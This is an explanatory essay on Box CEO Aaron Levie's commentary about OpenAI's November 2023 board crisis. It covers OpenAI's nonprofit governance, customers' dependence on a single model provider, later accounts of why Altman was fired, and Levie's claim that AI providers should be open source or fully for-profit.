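# Aaron Levie's commentary on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

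## The five days at OpenAI and Levie's position in the industry

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, posted about the crisis on X throughout, then discussed it on a podcast and at a Fortune conference. He mainly argued that thousands of companies depended on OpenAI, that the dismissal destroyed value, and that a company supplying AI models to other businesses should be either open source or fully for-profit. All three claims concern OpenAI's unusual structure at the time, in which the directors did not answer to the people who had funded it.

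### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Gifts and grants did not cover its computing costs, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion.

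By 2023 the business consisted of several legal entities, which *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes. Investors and employees held stakes in a partnership, OpenAI LP, which owned most of another company, OpenAI LLC. Microsoft owned a minority of OpenAI LLC. None of these stakes gave its holder control. The charity had a separate company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed OpenAI LLC and was the partnership's general partner, with the power to run it. The charity's board therefore governed all the entities below it. "Nonprofit control" in the argument that followed refers to this arrangement.

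OpenAI wrote in its charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz describe the directors' duties more narrowly, as owed to the charity in light of its charitable purposes. Under either description, the directors did not owe these duties to investors. Everyone who invested in OpenAI or took a job there signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. In its operating agreement, OpenAI LLC recommended thinking of an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

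Microsoft had invested $13 billion on these terms and had no seat on the board. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and a16z and the investment firm Tiger Global had no say either, Confino (2023) reported during the crisis in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out, but a charity has no shareholders, and the investors had bought into the entities beneath it. They did have practical leverage. Microsoft supplied the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on and, Confino noted, could withhold it.

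The board had six members in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four, so removing Altman from the board without his vote or Brockman's required all four of the other directors.

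### 17 to 22 November 2023

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman he was fired, and announced it soon afterwards. OpenAI (2023) said that a review by the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's work. It gave no examples, and a fuller account came only later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose the chair but keep his job at the company, but he resigned that evening. In a message to staff that he posted on X and Gizmodo reproduced, he wrote, "based on today's news, I quit."

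Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Confino cited. The same day, Nadella (2023) backed Murati in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* and told customers that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft "full access to everything we need" from OpenAI.

Over the weekend the two sides negotiated over a return, and Murati wanted to rehire Altman and Brockman. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her as interim chief with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella responded within hours by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft dates that statement to 19 November, while *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Robison, 2023) dates it to early Monday. The announcement came around midnight, so time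 zones probably explain the difference.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees sent the board a letter calling on it to resign, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and appoint new independent directors. According to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft team. This is a little softer than the promise to quit that press reports often described. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures out of about 700 staff in an early report, and by mid-afternoon more than 95 percent had signed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. One of them was Sutskever, whose vote the board had needed to remove Altman three days earlier. That evening Nadella told Bloomberg that Microsoft would take anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come. He also said that he wanted changes in how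 OpenAI was governed.

The board still had every formal power it had held on Friday, and neither investors nor employees could vote it out. But OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers, nearly all of whom were about to leave for its biggest backer, and nothing in the bylaws addressed such a departure.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. It was already Wednesday on the US East Coast, so accounts give either date. PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* named the three members of the new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. The deal did not return Altman or Brockman to the board.

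The company made the change official on 29 November. Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Murati was returning to her role as chief technology officer. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board, Fortune (2023) reported. The people in charge had changed, but a charity's board still governed the company, and investors still could not vote on who sat on that board. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI has since turned the business into a public benefit corporation that remains under the charity's control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns.

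### Levie as a customer of OpenAI

Levie's company was an OpenAI customer, and he had himself faced an attempt to remove him. Both facts affect how to read his commentary.

Levie co-founded Box in 2005 and was still running it in 2026. Box sells organisations online software for storing, managing, sharing and working on documents, with controls over who can see each file. In 2021 Bloomberg listed AstraZeneca, General Electric and Morgan Stanley among its clients. These are enterprise customers, businesses and public bodies that buy software for their own operations, usually under contracts that promise continuity. Box was a mid-sized firm for its industry. It took in $251.9 million in the first quarter of its 2023–24 financial year, or about $1 billion a year at that rate, according to Constellation Research's *Box CEO Levie on generative AI, productivity and platform neutrality* (2023).

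On 2 May 2023 Box announced Box AI, a set of features built on OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *Box embeds generative AI into its Content Cloud* (2023) described two main uses, asking questions about documents stored in Box and drafting new ones. OpenAI was the model provider, the company that develops AI models and supplies them to other businesses. Software like Box's normally sends requests to a model and receives answers through an interface called an API. If a bank employee asks about a contract's termination terms, for example, Box's software sends the question and the relevant text to the model, then shows the employee the reply. The bank deals only with Box, but the feature works only while the model provider's service is running.

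On an earnings call at the end of May, Levie stressed that it was important for Box to stay neutral between technology platforms while businesses rushed to adopt generative AI. By the autumn, though, Box was running a good deal on OpenAI's technology. Users could search their files by asking questions in ordinary language and have the AI help fill in requests for proposal, the long questionnaires that buyers send to potential suppliers. Box said these averaged 77 questions and took an employee a day and a half, according to TechTarget's *Box and OpenAI CEOs discuss the future of enterprise AI*.

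That article mainly covers a public conversation between Levie and Altman at BoxWorks, Box's annual user conference, which took place online that year. Box's *Keynote* page had advertised Altman as a guest in Levie's opening session. TechTarget gives the day only as Wednesday, but M+E Daily's *Box CEO* (2023) reports that Levie gave an investor briefing at BoxWorks on 11 October, which was a Wednesday. The conversation therefore took place a little over five weeks before the dismissal.

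The exchange was friendly, and TechTarget describes Levie and Altman as "longtime Silicon Valley friends", which is relevant to reading Levie's later posts. Levie asked whether Altman had expected ChatGPT to spread so fast. Altman said he had been "pretty sure", but added that no amount of testing replaces putting a product in front of people. He acknowledged that some people were already losing their jobs to AI, but predicted more and better jobs in the long run.

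Levie raised a customer's complaint that AI had to get cheaper before businesses could use it well. Altman expected prices to fall, though by less than people might hope, because users would keep asking for features that need more computing. He compared this to phone batteries, which never seem to last longer because each new phone uses up the extra capacity. He also said OpenAI was working on models that drew on more information about each user, connected to other applications and made fewer things up.

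Levie said that day that since the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier, "everybody's product roadmap is completely altered", a remark that anticipated what he would say in November. He was pleased that a whole industry had rebuilt its plans around one company's product.

### The vote on Levie's own seat

Two years earlier, Levie had kept his position at Box despite a challenge from Starboard Value, an activist fund that buys into companies to press for changes. Starboard bought 7.5 percent of Box in September 2019, when the shares had fallen 37 percent since Box went public in 2015. A settlement in March 2020 brought in new directors whom Starboard had approved, but in May 2021 Starboard nominated its own candidates for the three board seats up for election that year, including Levie's.

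Box and Starboard disagreed about what Starboard wanted. Box's *Schedule 14A* (2021), filed with the US securities regulator, said that Starboard's Peter Feld had repeatedly demanded that Box either sell itself or fire its chief executive. Starboard Value's *Schedule 14A* (2021) said that if one of its candidates took Levie's seat, Starboard intended to add him back to the board. The vote was for three of the ten board seats, not the post of chief executive, but Vanian (2021), in *Box CEO on his recent proxy battle victory*, reported that a Starboard win would have made it possible to force Levie out.

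Shareholders voted on 9 September 2021, and all three of Box's candidates won. Box's *Form 8-K* (2021) reported a preliminary count of 103.1 million votes for Levie and 34.6 million for Feld, Starboard's leading candidate. SiliconANGLE's *Box CEO Aaron Levie defeats Starboard’s bid to oust him* (2021) reported Feld's complaint that Box had skewed the result. Box had sold $500 million of voting preferred stock to a group led by the private equity firm KKR, then used much of the money to buy back ordinary shares from holders who might have wanted change. The preferred stock carried about 18.6 million votes. Even without all of those votes, Levie would have had more than twice Feld's total. The complaint is stronger in the case of Dana Evan, another Box director, who won with 57.2 million.

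Levie had about four months between Starboard's nominations and the vote, and spent part of that time meeting shareholders to make his case. He compared the experience to a political campaign. Altman, by contrast, had a few minutes' notice and no shareholders' meeting to appeal to. Levie told Vanian afterwards that the fight had been awkward, but that it was "actually great that capitalism affords shareholders the ability to have a different perspective". Vanian added that Levie might have seen it differently had he lost.

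## His claim that thousands of companies depended on OpenAI

The day after the board dismissed Altman, Levie wrote on X that this was "not your standard startup leadership shakeup" because "10,000's of startups are building on OpenAI" and had "assumed a certain degree of technical velocity and commercial stability". He said the news "instantly changes the structure of the industry".

The Hans India's *Tech leaders 'surprised' by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's departure* (2023) reproduced the post, dated 18 November, in a round-up of reactions. The other people quoted wrote about Altman and Brockman. Brian Chesky, chief executive of Airbnb, gave them his "full support", and Chris Anderson, the head of TED, compared the dismissal to Apple firing Steve Jobs. Levie also wrote about the two men in another post that day, calling it "nearly impossible to picture OpenAI without Sam and Greg". In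 his post about startups, he made a separate argument that other businesses had made plans assuming OpenAI would carry on as before, which a reader with no opinion of Altman could accept.

Those plans depended on two things. "Technical velocity" presumably meant that OpenAI's models would keep improving quickly, so a startup could design next year's product around a model that did not exist yet. "Commercial stability" meant roughly that OpenAI would survive and keep its service running on predictable terms. A walkout by researchers would slow the models' improvement long before it interrupted the service.

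Levie returned to the subject twice. On 22 November he was the guest on *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI. Now What?* (Big Technology Podcast, 2023), an episode whose topics included how companies were protecting themselves against further upheaval and the downsides of switching away from OpenAI. On 11 December he spoke at Brainstorm AI, a Fortune conference in San Francisco. *Box CEO Aaron Levie’s top takeaway from OpenAI meltdown* (Robison, 2023) reports that he gave companies' dependence on OpenAI as a key reason so many people had rallied behind Altman. "It was not your classic sort of leadership struggle or dynamic," he said.

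### The figure

By December, the "10,000's of startups" had become "tens of thousands of products". These are different counts, since one company can sell several products and many of the products belonged to firms that were not startups. Levie gave no source for the number in his post, and Robison reports none from the talk. "Building on" is also broad enough to cover both a company whose only product is a layer over OpenAI's model and a weekend prototype that nobody paid for.

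OpenAI had many business customers, and some were large. Wahba (2023), in *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny*, listed the bank Morgan Stanley, which used OpenAI's technology in a research chatbot for its wealth managers; the payments company Stripe, which used it to combat fraud; and the government of Iceland, which used it to translate foreign websites into Icelandic.

It is harder to say how deeply such customers depended on OpenAI, and Levie had supplied some evidence that large ones did not yet. In an interview two months before the crisis, CXOTalk's *Practical Advice on Enterprise AI from CEO of Box* (2023), he described a dinner with about 15 chief information officers from finance, property, media and other industries. He said all of them were diving into AI, but very few of their companies had put language models into company-wide use, and most were experimenting.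 A bank that loses an experiment can wait a month and start again, but a startup with one product and a year's cash may not be able to, so Levie was right to put startups at the centre of his claim, however many there were.

### How a product comes to depend on one model

In principle, a product's developers could send its API requests to another company's model, but replacing the model is hard because of everything they have adjusted to fit it.

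Levie told CXOTalk that Box, for example, had put a great deal of work into stopping its AI features from inventing answers. That work included refining its prompts, the written instructions that accompany each request. Developers reword a prompt and test it on sample questions until the answers are acceptable. A different model may respond differently to the same prompt, so a company that switches models has to rewrite and retest its prompts. Box also worked on its embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage so that software can find the passages relevant to a question. Different embedding models produce numbers that are not comparable, so a company that changes its embedding model has to convert all its documents again. Levie said some of Box's customers wanted to use AI on millions of documents.

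Prices and contracts also tie the product to its provider. Box included its AI features in an existing subscription plan, whereas model providers generally charge by the amount of text their models process. If the provider raised its prices, Box would bear the cost until it could change its own. Box had also promised customers that nobody would use their data to train a model or logs of their activity to improve one. It could keep that promise only if its provider agreed to the same terms, so a replacement would have to accept them before Box could send it any customer documents.

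Trouble at the provider therefore affects people who have never dealt with it. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online, had built its AI tutor, Khanmigo, on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. If GPT-4 had stopped working, Khanmigo would have stopped too, and teachers would have complained to Khan Academy, which could not have fixed the model. Khan Academy's founder, Salman Khan, spoke at Brainstorm AI on the same day as Levie. He said his team had gone to "the highest levels of contacts" it had at Microsoft to make sure the service would not be interrupted, Robison reports.

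Microsoft was a sensible place to ask, since it ran the computers that OpenAI's models used. But Khan Academy is famous and had senior contacts at Microsoft. A ten-person startup with the same problem would mostly have had to rely on news reports.

### Keeping the option to switch

Levie was already advising companies to avoid this dependence before the crisis. He told CXOTalk that the aim was to be "not overly wedded or stuck to just one particular model provider." He borrowed Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's distinction between two-way doors, which are decisions a company can reverse, and one-way doors, which it cannot. Levie considered building directly on one model a one-way door. To keep the choice reversible, he advised companies to put an abstraction layer between their business and the models. Every request passes through this layer, which is the company's own software and can switch between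 providers.

His reason in September was competition. He saw companies leapfrogging one another every week or two, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta as contenders. He did not mention that a provider's own board might throw it into crisis. An abstraction layer helps in both cases, though it helps less in a crisis. A company moving to a better model can switch when it is ready. In November 2023 a customer leaving OpenAI would have had to hurry, and would probably have ended up with a weaker model, since Levie had also said that OpenAI was "very clearly the leader". The layer redirects requests, but someone still has to redo the prompts and tests.

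It seems too harsh to say that small firms stuck with OpenAI had only themselves to blame, even though the remedy was known and Levie was recommending it. He conceded that building tightly on one provider is somewhat more efficient, and he said that the industry had not yet settled on standard designs for AI software. A startup racing to release its first product had good reason to use the best model available and worry about alternatives later. But it is fair to hold larger companies to his advice.

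### What customers did in November 2023

Many customers started looking for alternatives. By Monday 20 November, about 100 of OpenAI's clients had approached its rival Anthropic, and others had contacted Google Cloud and the model provider Cohere, according to a report in The Information that Wahba cites. Amazon Web Services set up a team to answer questions from OpenAI's customers.

Arjun Bansal, whose company Log10 makes tools for developers who build on language models, told CNBC that people were asking him how to try other providers "with minimal disruption to how their code is set up". PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Shakeup Has Companies Seeking Alternatives*, which summarises the CNBC report, adds that some of those interviewed blamed their unease on the upheaval rather than on Altman's departure. This supports Levie's argument about stability. It fits less well with his other post, which treated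 losing Altman and Brockman as the harm, because Altman's return would not fully reassure customers who disliked the upheaval.

Most of the people describing this rush had something to sell. Bansal's tools were useful to anyone changing providers. Martin Kon, the president of Cohere, reported a "significant increase" in inquiries and took it as proof that businesses value certainty. A week after Altman's return, Adam Selipsky, then head of Amazon Web Services, said the previous ten days had shown that "there will not be one model to rule them all". Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, notes that he said this just before his company announced Q, a business chatbot that draws on models from Cohere, Anthropic and Amazon.

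An inquiry also did not mean that a company had cancelled a contract. If Levie's figure was right, 100 companies were at most 1 percent of those building on OpenAI, although they had had only one working day to act and may have included some of the bigger ones. Not all the movement was a reaction to the crisis, since Morgan Stanley had planned to shift to Microsoft's services well before it, according to The Information.

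OpenAI's products seem to have kept working. On the Monday, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, posted that they were "operational and secure" and that staff were working around the clock. He had every reason to reassure people, but the customers in these accounts support his claim to some extent, since they describe making calls and backup plans, and none describes losing service. In those five days, the dismissal damaged confidence in the next year's service. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the existing models might well have stayed online while work on their successors stalled, and the startups in Levie's post would have lost the technical velocity they were counting on.

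Contracts gave little protection against that. Alexander Kirss of the research firm Gartner told Wahba that companies plan for losing a critical supplier, but that it is "rare" for their contracts to cover the risk of a change of chief executive. It is much harder to set a penalty for a research team losing its best people than for an outage.

### Box's own suppliers

Box had begun to add a second provider alongside OpenAI before the crisis. On 1 November, 16 days before the dismissal, Google Cloud (2023) announced that Box would also build on Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models. Box planned to use it for a feature that reads documents and tags their key details, so customers could find every contract about to expire or every invoice due that month. Levie had talked about staying neutral between platforms since the spring, so the board's actions did not prompt Box's move away from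 a single provider.

Box also had little revenue at stake yet. On its earnings call of 5 December, Levie said Box's AI features had only begun reaching subscribers in November. Dylan Smith, the chief financial officer, did not expect Box's newer products to add materially to the next year's revenue. But some customers had already moved to a more expensive plan at least partly to get the AI, and Levie expected more to follow. Box was exposed in much the way his post described, through plans and promises more than current income. In his prepared remarks, Levie discussed the Google partnership at some length and did not mention OpenAI.

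In March 2024 Box added the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models from its own cloud. Box described its AI features as running on a "platform-neutral framework" that could connect to the leading language models. Buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft gives a customer some protection if OpenAI collapses, but not if the models fall behind those of competitors. Google's models were a hedge against both risks.

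By early 2025, the design Levie had recommended to others was standard at Box. He said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Aaron Levie, CEO of Box, on Box AI, Enterprise Enthusiasm* that Box, which then had about 115,000 customer companies, reached AI models through an "abstraction layer". This lets Box change providers, but it still depends on them because it does not train its own model. According to TBPN Digest's *Aaron Levie on enterprise AI* (2025), the decision not to train one took about six and a half minutes, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into computing and training, and Box could not compete with them on money or talent.

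Levie has remained unwilling to predict a winner. In April 2026, on Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic's Direct Faceoff + Future of Agents*, he compared forecasting the AI market to "trying to predict anything about the cloud wars in like 2008". In June he discussed the risk that a provider will restrict customers who compete with it, which had played no part in the 2023 crisis. According to Semafor's *Cisco President Jeetu Patel and Box Co-Founder and CEO Aaron Levie* (2026), he defended Anthropic's right to restrict the use of its models to compete with it and expected market forces to settle such disputes. That view suits a company with several suppliers better than one whose only supplier is also its rival.

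He was more concerned about cost. He said the number of tokens used per task, the small pieces of text that providers bill for, had grown 10 to 100 times, and that businesses had not budgeted for the increase. Being able to switch providers helps when one becomes expensive, but much less when the work needs far more tokens, because that raises the bill at every provider.

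## Levie's judgement of the board's decision

Levie took a side in OpenAI's dispute, judging the people involved or their actions in four posts on X. At the time, the board's only public explanation was its brief statement about Altman's candour.

### The posts

In a post on 18 November, which The Hans India reproduced, Levie called OpenAI "nearly impossible to picture" without Altman and Brockman. "They made AI finally go mainstream after years of it never happening," he explained. This is generous to the two men, since ChatGPT also owed its success to OpenAI's researchers, including Sutskever, who had just voted to remove Altman. But Levie was talking about AI becoming popular, and Altman had a fair claim to credit for that. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, attribute his fame to raising large sums and betting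 on ambitious technology rather than to engineering brilliance.

Levie's harshest judgement was a conditional warning. He wrote that the outcome he had in mind "would be the wildest destruction of value by a board". After the board fired Altman, OpenAI could still keep most of its value if the staff stayed or Altman came back. Levie was presumably worried that the staff would leave and take with them the ability to build the next model. People can easily drop the condition when they repeat the phrase, which turns it into a claim that the board had already ruined the company.

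He also praised Nadella's "incredible execution", probably for moving quickly to hire Altman and Brockman. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* called that a "phenomenal outcome for Microsoft", which already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's existing technology and now stood to gain its people too.

The praise is a little at odds with the warning. If OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft, much of the value would have moved with them, and OpenAI's other backers would have borne the loss. Gordon and Murray (2023), in *What happens when you chase purpose without profit?*, likewise thought the dismissal might end up benefiting Microsoft. "Destruction" describes what those other backers stood to lose better than it describes what would have happened to the technology.

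Levie responded to Altman's return: "Insane situation. Fantastic conclusion." It was a good result for a customer, because the people and the product were back where they had been. But it was early to call it a conclusion. Ten days after the dismissal, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* described the result as "a barely modified status quo", but warned that the new board and a promised investigation could still spoil the outcome for Altman.

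### Acceleration and safety

Many people saw the dispute over Altman as part of a larger one between effective altruists and effective accelerationists over how fast to develop AI. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, part of which gives priority to preventing catastrophe from AI. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wanted AI developed as fast as possible. Robison placed Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, among the effective altruists, but noted that the division inside OpenAI was less clear-cut than this.

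Levie's Big Technology Podcast episode covered the fight between the two camps, whether anyone should be concerned about AI safety, and how Altman had "let this happen". At the Fortune conference in December, he described the camps as two growing factions in Silicon Valley. Robison reported that Levie leaned towards acceleration, but his main conclusion was that "we" needed to "land the plane as an ecosystem on this topic ASAP".

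Levie probably meant that the industry should agree on a position soon so that companies could get on with building, which is a natural wish for someone who sells software to cautious businesses. But the two camps disagreed about whether building quickly was safe. People who think AI might kill everyone have little reason to value agreement for its own sake, and a quick settlement that let everyone continue at full speed would have given the accelerationists what they wanted.

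Levie's expectations about AI help explain why he leans against the board's decision. On the Big Technology Podcast in February 2026, he predicted that life would feel "relatively normal" in five or ten years, and added, "There's not going to be some kind of crazy sci fi movie." A board that puts a successful company at risk for the sake of caution will look reckless to someone who expects that, though someone who thinks catastrophe is likely might think the same board was slow to act.

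### What the board told people at the time

During the first weekend it was reasonable to think that the board had fired Altman over safety. Lichtenberg and Ivanova reported that a person with direct knowledge had told Bloomberg that Altman and the directors clashed over the pace of development, how to commercialise products and how to reduce potential harms. Gruber (2023) quoted similar reporting by the journalist Kara Swisher, whose sources added that the directors who voted against Altman found him "manipulative and headstrong". Gruber himself saw "a deep philosophical fissure". He reread OpenAI's charter and thought it "doesn't sound anything at all like the company Altman has been running". He was mostly surprised that the board had taken so long to notice.

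Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting on the afternoon of the dismissal. He told employees he understood why they used the word "coup" but disagreed, according to a report in The Information reproduced by AIPressRoom. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said. Asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it". Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whom Gruber also quoted, wrote that the meeting "didn't reveal much more" about the reasons for the dismissal.

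The directors were no more forthcoming with OpenAI's executives. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither. Levie can hardly be blamed for not weighing evidence that the board would not share with the people running the company. But the board may have had a good reason that it did not give, and his posts left little room for that possibility.

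### What came out later

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati told directors about her doubts about Altman's leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever began to document what he did. The board voted on 16 November, the day before it told him. Murati has disputed some accounts of her role. She told staff in 2024 that she had never approached the board about Altman but had answered individual directors' questions, and that she had already given him the same criticism directly.

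Toner gave a fuller account on a podcast, The TED AI Show, in May 2024. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases lying outright. She said directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper he disliked.

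An account from outside the company supports part of this. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes testing GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour as a red-teamer before its release. He got the impression that the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards. This fits Toner's complaint that too little information reached the directors. It also reflects badly on them, because a director of an AI company can ask to try its most important product.

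OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate, and in March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

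If WilmerHale was right, the story of two warring camps explained much less than it seemed to in November. But trust and safety are hard to separate on a board like this one. Its directors had to judge whether OpenAI was developing AI safely, and they relied on Altman for much of what they knew. If they could not believe him, they could not do that job, even if they had no objection to any particular product. The new board, which chose what to publish, also had good reason to want the matter closed.

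Sutskever's testimony in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit Elon Musk brought over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, became public in late 2025. He said he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came from Murati, and he acknowledged that he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

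This evidence makes the board's case considerably stronger than it looked to Levie, although much of it comes from people who voted to remove Altman. It shows that the directors had a serious complaint within their remit. But Levie was warning about the consequences of firing Altman, and a board can have good grounds for a decision that still wrecks the company.

### OpenAI's valuation since

OpenAI was worth about $86 billion in late 2023, according to Robison. Many of those who signed the letter demanding Altman's return also had money at stake, because employees had been preparing to sell some of their shares at roughly that valuation when the board acted. The sale went through in early 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion, so investors had evidently not marked the company down much.

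OpenAI was worth $500 billion by the end of October 2025, when it completed its restructuring, according to EnterpriseAM (2025). That is nearly six times its 2023 valuation. EnterpriseAM also mentioned reports of a possible stock market listing at $1 trillion. In February 2026, the Big Technology Podcast, with Levie as its guest, discussed a fundraising round of about $100 billion, more than the company was worth when the board fired Altman.

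These numbers rule out lasting financial damage to OpenAI from the five days, but they are no evidence that Levie was exaggerating. He was warning about what would follow if events continued as they were going, and they stopped because the board gave in. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have been worth with Altman and most of the researchers at Microsoft, though it would surely have been far less than $86 billion, since investors were paying mainly for future models and the people who would build them had threatened to leave.

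The growth also doesn't show that Altman was as indispensable as Levie thought. Investors' enthusiasm for AI raised other companies' valuations too. OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which Altman has never run, was valued at $965 billion, according to a Fortune headline from June 2026. Some of the increase in OpenAI's valuation is just the money it raised, which counts towards a company's worth.

A valuation also leaves out much of what people might mean by "value". In an interview with Fortune (2026), former OpenAI researcher Ho argued that AI labs capture only a fraction of the value their models create in the economy. If so, most of the good OpenAI does, and any harm, affects people who own no part of the company. Ho still held OpenAI shares that he could not sell.

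### Value to whom

The most serious objection to Levie's post is that he judged the board's decision by the wrong standard, because the board's duty was to the mission, as investors had accepted. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine made this point in a joke that Willison quoted on his blog. In Levine's hypothetical, the board pays the investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. The investors wail, but "that is what they agreed to", and they have no legal recourse.

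On this view, a board that wiped out $86 billion to prevent a disaster would have done its job. A charity might consider the loss well worth it, even though a shareholder could call it destruction of value.

In November 2023, the board might not have had an OpenAI to go back to, as it does in Levine's story. A charity that wants to steer the development of AI cannot do much of that without staff. Voss (2023), an OpenAI employee, appealed to the directors in these terms on 21 November. She defended the company's leaders and urged the board to consider the company's "real and tangible value" to people. The board did have to care about this kind of value, and it would have suffered along with the share price.

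The directors had an answer to this. Sutskever testified that executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission, and that Toner replied to the effect that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, though the remark sounds callous, because a charity whose purpose is safe AI could reasonably prefer having no company to having a dangerous one.

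If OpenAI had collapsed, the same researchers would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, under directors who answered to shareholders. The charity would have lost its influence over them, with little or no gain in safety. By Monday, therefore, Levie's worry about investors' money and the board's duty to its mission were both reasons to prevent a collapse, whatever the merits of the original complaint.

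The threatened walkout does not mean the directors should have kept a chief executive they could not trust. If such a threat made a dismissal wrong, no board could ever remove a popular leader. But the directors could have prepared for a walkout by explaining their reasons to the executives and lining up a successor who would stay on their side. They had expected pressure from investors and the press. Because senior people at OpenAI had complained about Altman, the directors did not expect a revolt inside the company. Sutskever testified that he had thought employees would not feel strongly either way.

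## His claim that AI providers must be open source or fully for-profit

During the crisis, Levie warned on X of "ambiguously motivated boards" and argued that a model provider should be either open source or fully for-profit, ending the post with "There's no third way." He still held this view on 11 December, when he told the Fortune conference, "The main takeaway is, don't have weird corporate structures. It never ends well." Robison reports that he also thought the affair had produced far too much drama for the number of takeaways.

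"It never ends well" is too strong. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both businesses have outside shareholders. Research has found foundation-owned companies fairly profitable, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) explain why these arrangements are calmer than OpenAI's. Hershey's trust uses money from the company to fund a school, so its trustees want profits much as other shareholders do. OpenAI's charity existed to make AI benefit humanity, which might mean turning down profitable work. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with controllers whose mission conflicts so sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the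 ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Levie's rule is easier to defend if it applies only to companies like these.

### The reasoning

Levie stated the rule in a sentence or two, but the argument behind it is fairly easy to reconstruct. Customers need a provider whose behaviour they can predict. A for-profit company loses money when it lets customers down, so its board has a reason to keep the service running. With open source, a business that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the model whatever the developer's board does. A nonprofit that controls a company and keeps the weights private offers neither protection, because its directors may act for reasons unrelated to sales and customers cannot run the model themselves.

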